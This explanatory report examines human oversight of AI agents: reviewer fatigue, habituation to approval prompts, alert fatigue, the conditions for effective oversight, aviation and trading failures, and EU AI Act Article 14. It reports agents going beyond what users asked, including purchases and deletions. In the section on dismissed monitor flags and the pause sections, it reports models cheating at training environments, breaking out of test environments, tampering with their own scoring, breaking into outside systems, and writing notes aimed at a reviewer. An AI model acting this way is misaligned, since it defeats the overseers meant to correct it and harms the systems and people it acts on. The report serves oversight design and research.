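The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about escalation is that testers saw routine prompts. Only one command was dangerous, and nobody had told them that any particular command was suspicious. A reviewer who receives an escalated case knows that a monitor has flagged it, and ideally has a case file that explains why. The 13.6% figure therefore should not be used as the reviewer's catch rate in the cost rule. The experiment is much better evidence about routine approval, which many companies also count as human oversight.

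Reviewers performed much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

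Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to form a habit. Overreach was also common enough to keep them alert. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because some overreach is welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly a failure of attention.

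### Why users approve 97% of prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic reads the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users do reject some requests, but plans may deserve more rejections. Users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most single commands are too minor to have a view about. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Users who reject a plan are usually rejecting the approach, so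 the 39% is weak evidence of how many dangerous commands the same users would catch.

Many prompts also give people too little information to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative design. Plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, the prompt was uninformative in 31, and a few reports had both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a well-rested, careful user can't determine from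 the prompt.

Another explanation is that experienced users check the work in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works, or review the result afterwards, depending on the importance of the task and the time available. Following or reviewing an agent's work suits actions that people can undo, unlike the PocketOS deletion.

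Good evidence still suggests that many people just want the prompts to go away. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. That sample is tiny, but Anthropic's usage data also support this conclusion. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows any shell command or a practical equivalent. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remain after many users have turned theirs off.

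Each of these explanations is probably true of some reviewers. They matter because software may mistake repeated approval for a preference and stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, since a user may have approved the last 50 requests out of fatigue.

### Code reviewers over seven months

Habituation should also appear over months, as people get used to an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in public software projects. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents.

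| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines also fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. The changes had not become smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

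Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust. A growing workload may have pushed them towards approval. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. They favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents in the study received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge having no direct measure of code quality. Counting the defects that reviewers let through would help settle the question. If defects per approved change stayed level while approvals rose, the extra trust was probably justified.

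The change is also modest compared with the figures for permission prompts. Even in their later reviews, these reviewers approved outright only about 37% of the time. Code reviewers can see the full code change and have a reason to care about it, since they may have to maintain the code.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If accuracy falls with load, sending people more cases could in principle make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* explores this with a simulation on its 125 agent actions. The reviewer's reliability on the ℓ-th case is

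*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per case, reaching 60% at case 45 and the floor of 20% at case 65, where it stays.

If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer's average reliability under the formula is about 48%, so about 52% of dangerous actions would get through if they were evenly spread. In the simulation, 57% got through, presumably because somewhat more of them came late in the order. If the guard escalates only the 64% of actions it scores as riskiest, it lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer stays fresher for the rest, and the total share of dangerous actions that get through falls to 42%.

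| Capacity *C* | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

None of this was measured in people. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, and the result that escalating everything is worse follows from that assumption, as the paper states. The simulation also assumes that reviewers are perfect when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught 17% at their freshest, which is below the lowest rate the simulation assigns to an exhausted reviewer.

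The result also depends on the order of the cases. In this model, an extra escalation does harm only by making the reviewer see later cases further into the day. If the reviewer took the riskiest cases first, extra low-risk cases would come at the end and couldn't affect the earlier judgements. Even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous actions in these extra cases, whereas automatic approval would catch none. Under the same assumptions, escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through.

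A company can use this ordering when agents stop in a safe state and their cases can wait. It is harder when cases need an answer as they arrive, because nobody knows whether a worse one will come an hour later. The order in which people see cases may therefore matter as much as how many there are. (Volume is also a security concern, because an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer.)

### What security analysts report

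Security analysts have worked under this kind of load for years. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and most of those alarms were *benign triggers*, where the software correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, which are errors by the software. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture that the analyst called a "drop table". "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because it might also catch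 a real attack.

If a monitor keeps flagging an AI agent's nightly clean-up job that the company has approved, making the monitor less sensitive to deletions would also make it miss unauthorised ones. Giving the monitor information about the job removes the false alarms without causing that problem. Analysts in the study likewise wanted alarms to include the reason they fired and to take account of the customer's network and business.

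The paper opens with a failed escalation. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool. That is plausible, but the case doesn't show that earlier false alarms led people to ignore this correct one.

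Interviews with 21 people, mostly in Britain, can't show how often fatigue causes a missed attack. Alahmadi and colleagues also note an earlier interview study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

Newer surveys suggest that the load has grown:

- In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who met them "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20%.
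- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%.
- A mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each one ten minutes, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026).

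Companies that sell security products paid for all three, and their sales depend on customers believing they have too many alerts. The volumes are still plausible. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, almost 80,000 a day.

The Ponemon figures come to about 230 investigations per person per day. If all seven people worked eight hours on nothing else, each investigation would get about two minutes. This is alert fatigue in the strict sense, and better concentration wouldn't fix it. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tools' own scores, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

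Analysts can also struggle to explain alarms when they have time to think. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre. They correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well. An analyst who expects most alarms to be false can often be right without understanding the case, but may miss a real attack that resembles a familiar false alarm.

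### Matching the remedy to the problem

**Fewer and better flags** are the obvious answer to alert fatigue. Uetz and colleagues tested a ranking method that security teams already use and that needs no training data. An alert ranks higher if its rule is severe or rarely fires, if many alerts or several different kinds hit the same machine within a short time, or if the alerts don't follow a regular schedule. Across eight datasets, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one averaged 92% (an AUROC of 0.92), compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. With one real alert among 100 false ones, a reviewer would on average read 8 false alerts before the real one instead of 28.

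That is a large saving, but the researchers tested the ranking on data, not with analysts, and most of the data came from test networks. A single catastrophic command from an AI agent may raise only one flag, so rules that look for clusters of flags would rank it too low unless they also gave enough weight to severity or rarity.

Fewer flags may not make people judge each one better. In another of Yan's groups, a model chose which actions to show people. It cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and kept all seven cases of overreach, so 70% of the prompts showed a real problem. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw every action. However, 18 prompts may have been too few to tire people in the first place.

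Yan also let a group write standing rules, and they blocked only 97 of 245 cases of overreach (40%). They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came to them. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

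**Batching** means collecting cases and reviewing them together, so reviewers can start with the riskiest. But it delays decisions, and if the screen has an "approve all" button, a reviewer may approve 40 cases with one careless decision. Many users also seem to find the end of a task too late for confirmation. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, though this preference isn't evidence of better decisions.

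**Plan-level review** addresses both repetition and uninformative prompts, because the reviewer sees the whole approach and makes one decision. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. However, a plan to "clean up the test environment" looks harmless, and the agent may only later choose the command that deletes live data. A company that relies on plan approval needs a monitor that flags departures from the plan, and the reviewer needs to know which actions the approval covers.

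**Load limits** cap the number of cases per reviewer. They make sense if accuracy falls as load rises, but a company has to know the load at which it starts to fall. *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes a study of real reviewers that would, to its author's knowledge, produce the first measured fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions. A company could measure its own curve by planting known bad cases early and late in reviewers' shifts. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80% caught to 60%, it would need about 80 planted cases early and 80 late. Cases above the cap get the default decision, so if the default is approval, the cap protects accuracy on the reviewed cases by approving the rest without review.

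Rotating reviewers should help with vigilance decline, because they return to the task after doing something else. It helps less with habituation if every reviewer sees the same stream of harmless prompts, since they will all learn the same habit. Rotation can also take cases away from the specialist who understands them. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation for code review, along with audits of reviewers who approve many changes in a row.

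A long run of approvals is more suspicious when more of the flags are real. If one flag in four is a real problem, a perfect reviewer would approve any given 20 cases in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so a run that long is worth checking. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same reviewer would approve 20 in a row 98% of the time, and an audit would mostly interrupt reviewers who had done nothing wrong.

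## What makes an intervention effective

A rested reviewer with a short queue can still fail to prevent harm. The stop button may not work, the reviewer may misread the problem, or the chosen remedy may make it worse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they meet four conditions:

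- *Causal power*: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

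### Losing one condition at a time

On the night of 1 July 2002, two minutes before two aircraft collided near Lake Constance, an automatic alert warned a radar controller in Karlsruhe that they were getting too close. The controller tried to phone Zurich, where another controller was responsible for both aircraft, but could not get a connection, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The Karlsruhe controller understood the danger and wanted to prevent the collision, but had no way to do so.

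Knight Capital's engineers had causal power but lacked epistemic access. While the firm's router flooded the market with orders, they had full access to its servers and every reason to stop the losses, but they removed the wrong software and made the problem worse, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Self-control is harder to isolate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of driverless cars, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. But someone whose mind has wandered doesn't see the hazard, so they lack knowledge as well as self-control. A clearer example is a reviewer who recognises that a command deletes live data but clicks "approve" anyway out of habit.

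As an example of conflicting intentions, the paper describes a hiring manager who must correct an AI system's unfair rankings but must also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct a ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager may leave it alone. Company rules can create the same conflict. If reviewers have to file a report when they override the system but not when they agree with it, some will agree in order to avoid the report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

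Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also common conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A company therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer if it gave them no real power or no useful information. People seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, which may not reflect how well people prevent crashes.

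The definition is vague on purpose. It requires "sufficient" power and knowledge without specifying how much, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts. It is still useful for finding the weakest point in a design. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66%, and perfecting one of them would raise that to 73%. (The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because failures tend to coincide. Exhaustion, for example, can weaken a reviewer's knowledge, self-control and motivation at once.)

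### Why running tests didn't expose silent defects

People can put a lot of effort into checking an agent's work and still not learn what they need to know. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed hidden automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functionality.

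The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a *silent* defect, which broke one of the stated requirements without making the checks fail.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how confident and thorough people think they were, which participants rated from 1 to 5.
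- *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check the work, such as reading code or running extra tests.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

The three came apart. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They also did plenty of checking, and went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Their attempts ended as follows:

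| What happened | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. For example, in one task the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask which requirement the code might not meet. Many instead asked the agent to "check" its own code, which let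 the agent that made the mistake choose what to check.

Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect after finding it. Still, a company that measures its reviewers' diligence by counting clicks and test runs could reward reviewers who miss defects.

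Feedback may help people fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of these defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of their checks tested the right thing. Practice could explain some of this improvement. An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

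The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The tasks were also short and artificial, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because little was at stake. The results are more useful as a guide to what belongs in a case file. "All tests passed" gives a reviewer little information unless the file also lists any untested requirements.

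### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

A reviewer can reject a monitor's flag even when it is correct. AI companies train models partly on *environments*, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat for a higher score. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag suspect environments and people review the flags. The company admits that in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

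Anthropic doesn't say how many dismissals were wrong or why. Overload is one plausible cause, since Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers may also have lacked knowledge, because they may need to understand a task in detail to see how a model could cheat at it.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how much harm they can do. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Training on a few overlooked environments is much milder exposure, and Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. But the company suspects that its failure to remove all such flaws contributed to its models' real break-ins.

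Wrong dismissals are also hard to notice afterwards, because they look like false alarms in the records. Suppose 25 of 100 flags are correct and reviewers dismiss 10 of those 25. The records will show a precision of 15% instead of 25%, and a manager may blame the monitor. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. During a freeze in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its environments and returned them to use only after somebody had fixed them.

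### Testing a remedy by replay

A reviewer who correctly identifies a problem still has to choose what to do about it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a way to measure the quality of that choice. They recorded AI agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and correcting stock levels. Other AI models then had to repair the runs that failed, by changing a single action:

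1. The model names a step in the run and a replacement for the agent's action at that step.
2. Software restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The same agent continues from there on its own. The software repeats this five times and records how often the agent succeeds.
4. As a placebo, the software replays the agent's *original* action from the same point, also five times.

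The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo. Without the placebo, a model would get credit for luck, since agents behave a little differently each time. When the researchers replayed original actions at random steps, the agents succeeded 28% of the time without any help.

In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed the final check because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced that email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, instead changed the agent's refund one step earlier, which made the result worse. The agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five attempts when its own refund was left alone.

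Over 62 failed runs, the best model scored 51 points, and the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably.

In a second test, models supervised runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run was going to fail. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed, to measure false alarms. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failing runs:

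| Model | Repair after the fact | Live supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the leading models at diagnosing failures afterwards, but it was the weakest of the five live supervisors. Its drop of 14.5 points is the only difference in the table that chance is unlikely to explain. (The fifth supervisor, a small open model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was statistically level with the best.)

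GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 good ones, so detection doesn't explain the gap. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early. An agent that has just read the right policy can still make the same mistake 20 steps later, so correcting the refund itself is more reliable.

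The supervisors in this experiment were models and the shop was a simulation, so the experiment can't establish that human reviewers have the same weakness. But it suggests that a company shouldn't choose its live reviewers by the quality of their incident reports. The company could instead test reviewers by pausing recorded runs before an irreversible step, asking each reviewer what to do, and carrying out the answers in a copy of the system.

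### From one action to a whole deployment

The replay test allows only one kind of remedy. A real reviewer can choose among interventions that reach further and further, as they would have in the PocketOS deletion:

| Intervention | In the PocketOS case | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit or block one action | Cancel the delete command | The agent may try another command |
| Roll back | Restore the database | It fails if the backups are gone too, and can't recall a sent email |
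| Revoke access | Remove the credential that permits deletion | The agent may do harm with its remaining access |
| Stop the agent | End the run | Other agents may have the same fault |
| Pause the deployment | Stop every coding agent in the company | The cause remains, and useful work stops too |

Anthropic used most of this range in 2026. The classifier that blocks attempted escapes from Anthropic's test environments also ends the task. In February, the company rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. It resumed training from a copy saved before the behavior began and changed the environments that had led to it. Anthropic also reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to its models' weights and customers' data.

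Anthropic's broadest interventions were pauses. After its models broke into outside systems, it paused its own and its partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In April it had already frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month. None of these pauses involved withdrawing a product from customers, which would cost far more and affect people who had no part in the problem.

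Anthropic also set conditions for ending these pauses. Without such conditions, a pause tends to end when someone influential becomes impatient. Partners could resume once they had adopted a list of safety practices, and each environment repaired during the April freeze needed a new certification.

A broad intervention causes more disruption if the suspicion is wrong, but a narrow one is more likely to miss the cause. When reviewers know the cause, they can usually choose the narrowest remedy that removes it. When they don't, and the damage is growing, it makes more sense to start with a broad intervention that they can reverse, provided the system can halt in a safe state, and look for the cause afterwards. Knight Capital instead looked for the cause before stopping its system.

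### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers of its order router, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the missed server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. A later change to the code had disconnected the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending new orders.

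Knight's systems began sending the 97 emails at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. The emails contained a useful clue, the error message "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read messages of this type. They didn't use the emails after the market opened either, when engineers were searching for the cause named in them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw huge positions building up in one internal account. They couldn't quickly tell where these came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool fell behind on busy days and didn't display the account's $2 million limit. Within 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

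The engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

When a system fails right after an update, undoing the update is often a good response, provided the old version is safe with current inputs. At Knight it wasn't. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whichever server or software was at fault, so the engineers could have done it without knowing the cause. It would have delayed customers' orders, but Knight was losing an average of more than $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

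The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance can be short. For example, it could authorise anyone on duty to disconnect the router if an account exceeds ten times its limit and nobody can explain why within two minutes.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

Knight's staff had no instruction to follow. The crew of a Tupolev passenger jet over the German town of Überlingen had two, and they were opposites. Both aircraft that the Karlsruhe controller had seen were flying at 36,000 feet, and both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to avoid a collision. The two units coordinate, so that if one crew should climb, the other receives an instruction to descend. The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

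| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the other aircraft, a Boeing cargo jet, to descend. Both descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
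| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

By the time of the collision, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that had stayed level. Both crews would also have been safe if they had followed TCAS. The danger arose because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

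The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main phone lines and the visual collision warning on his screen. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, but the copilot placed it on their left.

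The crew had no clear rule for such a conflict. International regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the wording of the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But training guidance from 1997, which the UN's aviation agency quotes in a later letter (ICAO, 2022), had already correctly recommended that pilots follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller. FlightGlobal reports that in 2001 two airliners over Japan had already come within 10 metres of each other after one crew followed TCAS and the other ignored its instruction to climb.

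Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended making that advice compulsory, and ICAO approved amended procedures for 2003. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* still preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in avoiding a collision.

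EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later case in which crews followed the rule. A controller told a Boeing 737 crew to climb, but the aircraft's TCAS instructed them to descend. Both that crew and the crew of the other aircraft followed TCAS, and the planes passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. One success doesn't prove that the rule works in general, but it shows how the rule resolves the kind of conflicting instructions that led to the deaths at Überlingen.

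A monitor and a reviewer can conflict in the same way. For example, a monitor might freeze an agent halfway through moving a database while a reviewer tells the agent to finish the move. Pilots trust TCAS over the controller because it coordinates both aircraft and because, according to FlightGlobal, its data are faster and more accurate than the controller's radar. A monitor that receives one command and no information about the user's task has neither advantage, so it should not always override the reviewer. As in aviation, though, priority needs to be settled in advance, and everyone involved needs to be told when an automatic intervention has begun. For most agent actions, a sensible rule is that an automatic block stands until a named person lifts it, because a delayed command usually does less harm than a wrong one.

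### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and to 2 August 2028 for some systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

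Article 14 lists what providers must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues compared the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024 with their four conditions:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Epistemic access |
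| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power and self-control |

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law barely addresses intentions, although its penalties give companies a reason to care about them.

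Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection. It is very specific about a stop button but vague about how well an overseer must understand the system. It singles out one psychological bias among many. It also mentions the system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. Knight's engineers, for example, needed to know that incoming orders still carried the old setting.

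A larger problem is that the list concerns abilities, which people often don't use. Participants in the coding study knew that the automatic checks were limited, and they could read, change or reject the agent's code. They still failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. Courts will have to decide whether a provider that gives overseers every ability on the list has also met Article 14's broader requirement that oversight be effective.

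## What the system does while it waits

Even a quick reviewer needs minutes, so designers must decide what the system does in the meantime. Most make it stop, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise calls for a halt in a "safe state". But whether stopping is safe depends on what the system was doing.

### When stopping does harm

Engineers use four terms for what a system does when a part breaks or an answer doesn't arrive:

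- A *fail-safe* system moves to a condition in which it can do little harm. When a train's brake pipe loses air pressure, for example, the brakes come on.
- A *fail-closed* control blocks whatever it was checking.
- A *fail-open* control lets it through.
- A *fail-operational* system keeps working, perhaps less well. An airliner that loses one engine can still fly to an airport.

Failing closed isn't always safe. An electronic door that stays locked during a power cut protects the laptops in an office, but it can trap people in a fire. A door that fails open, unlocking when the power goes out, is safer for the people inside.

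A missing reviewer creates the same choice as a broken part, because the system lacks an answer it needs. In each of these cases, simply stopping would do harm:

| System | What happens if it just stops | A safer way to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless car in a junction | Other cars may hit it, and it blocks ambulances | Clear the junction, then stop at the kerb |
| Database migration with half the records moved | The application can't find half the customers | Finish or undo the current batch, then pause |
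| Insulin pump | The patient's blood sugar rises over several hours | Deliver a preset background dose and sound an alarm |

Stopping an insulin pump is often the right response to low blood sugar and may be safe for half an hour, but after several hours without insulin, someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill. A safe state can therefore have a time limit, and a designer needs to know whether a reviewer will respond before it runs out.

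It is usually better to ask before the system reaches a point where it can't safely stop, because a monitor that objects halfway through leaves the reviewer with only bad options. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode blocks migrations of live databases by default, so the question comes up before any records have moved.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's J3016 standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls a car's safe state the *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 car may rely on a person in the driver's seat to take over, but a Level 4 car, such as one of Waymo's driverless taxis, must be able to reach this condition without human help.

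"Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can reach in the circumstances, which may still be high. A car with a faulty sensor might drive slowly to a car park, while one that has lost its steering may have to stop in its lane. Both can count as minimal risk under the standard.

The definition is also about crashes. A stationary car with its hazard lights on may be unlikely to cause one, but it can still hold up a fire engine. A few hundred such cars can make a city's traffic much worse.

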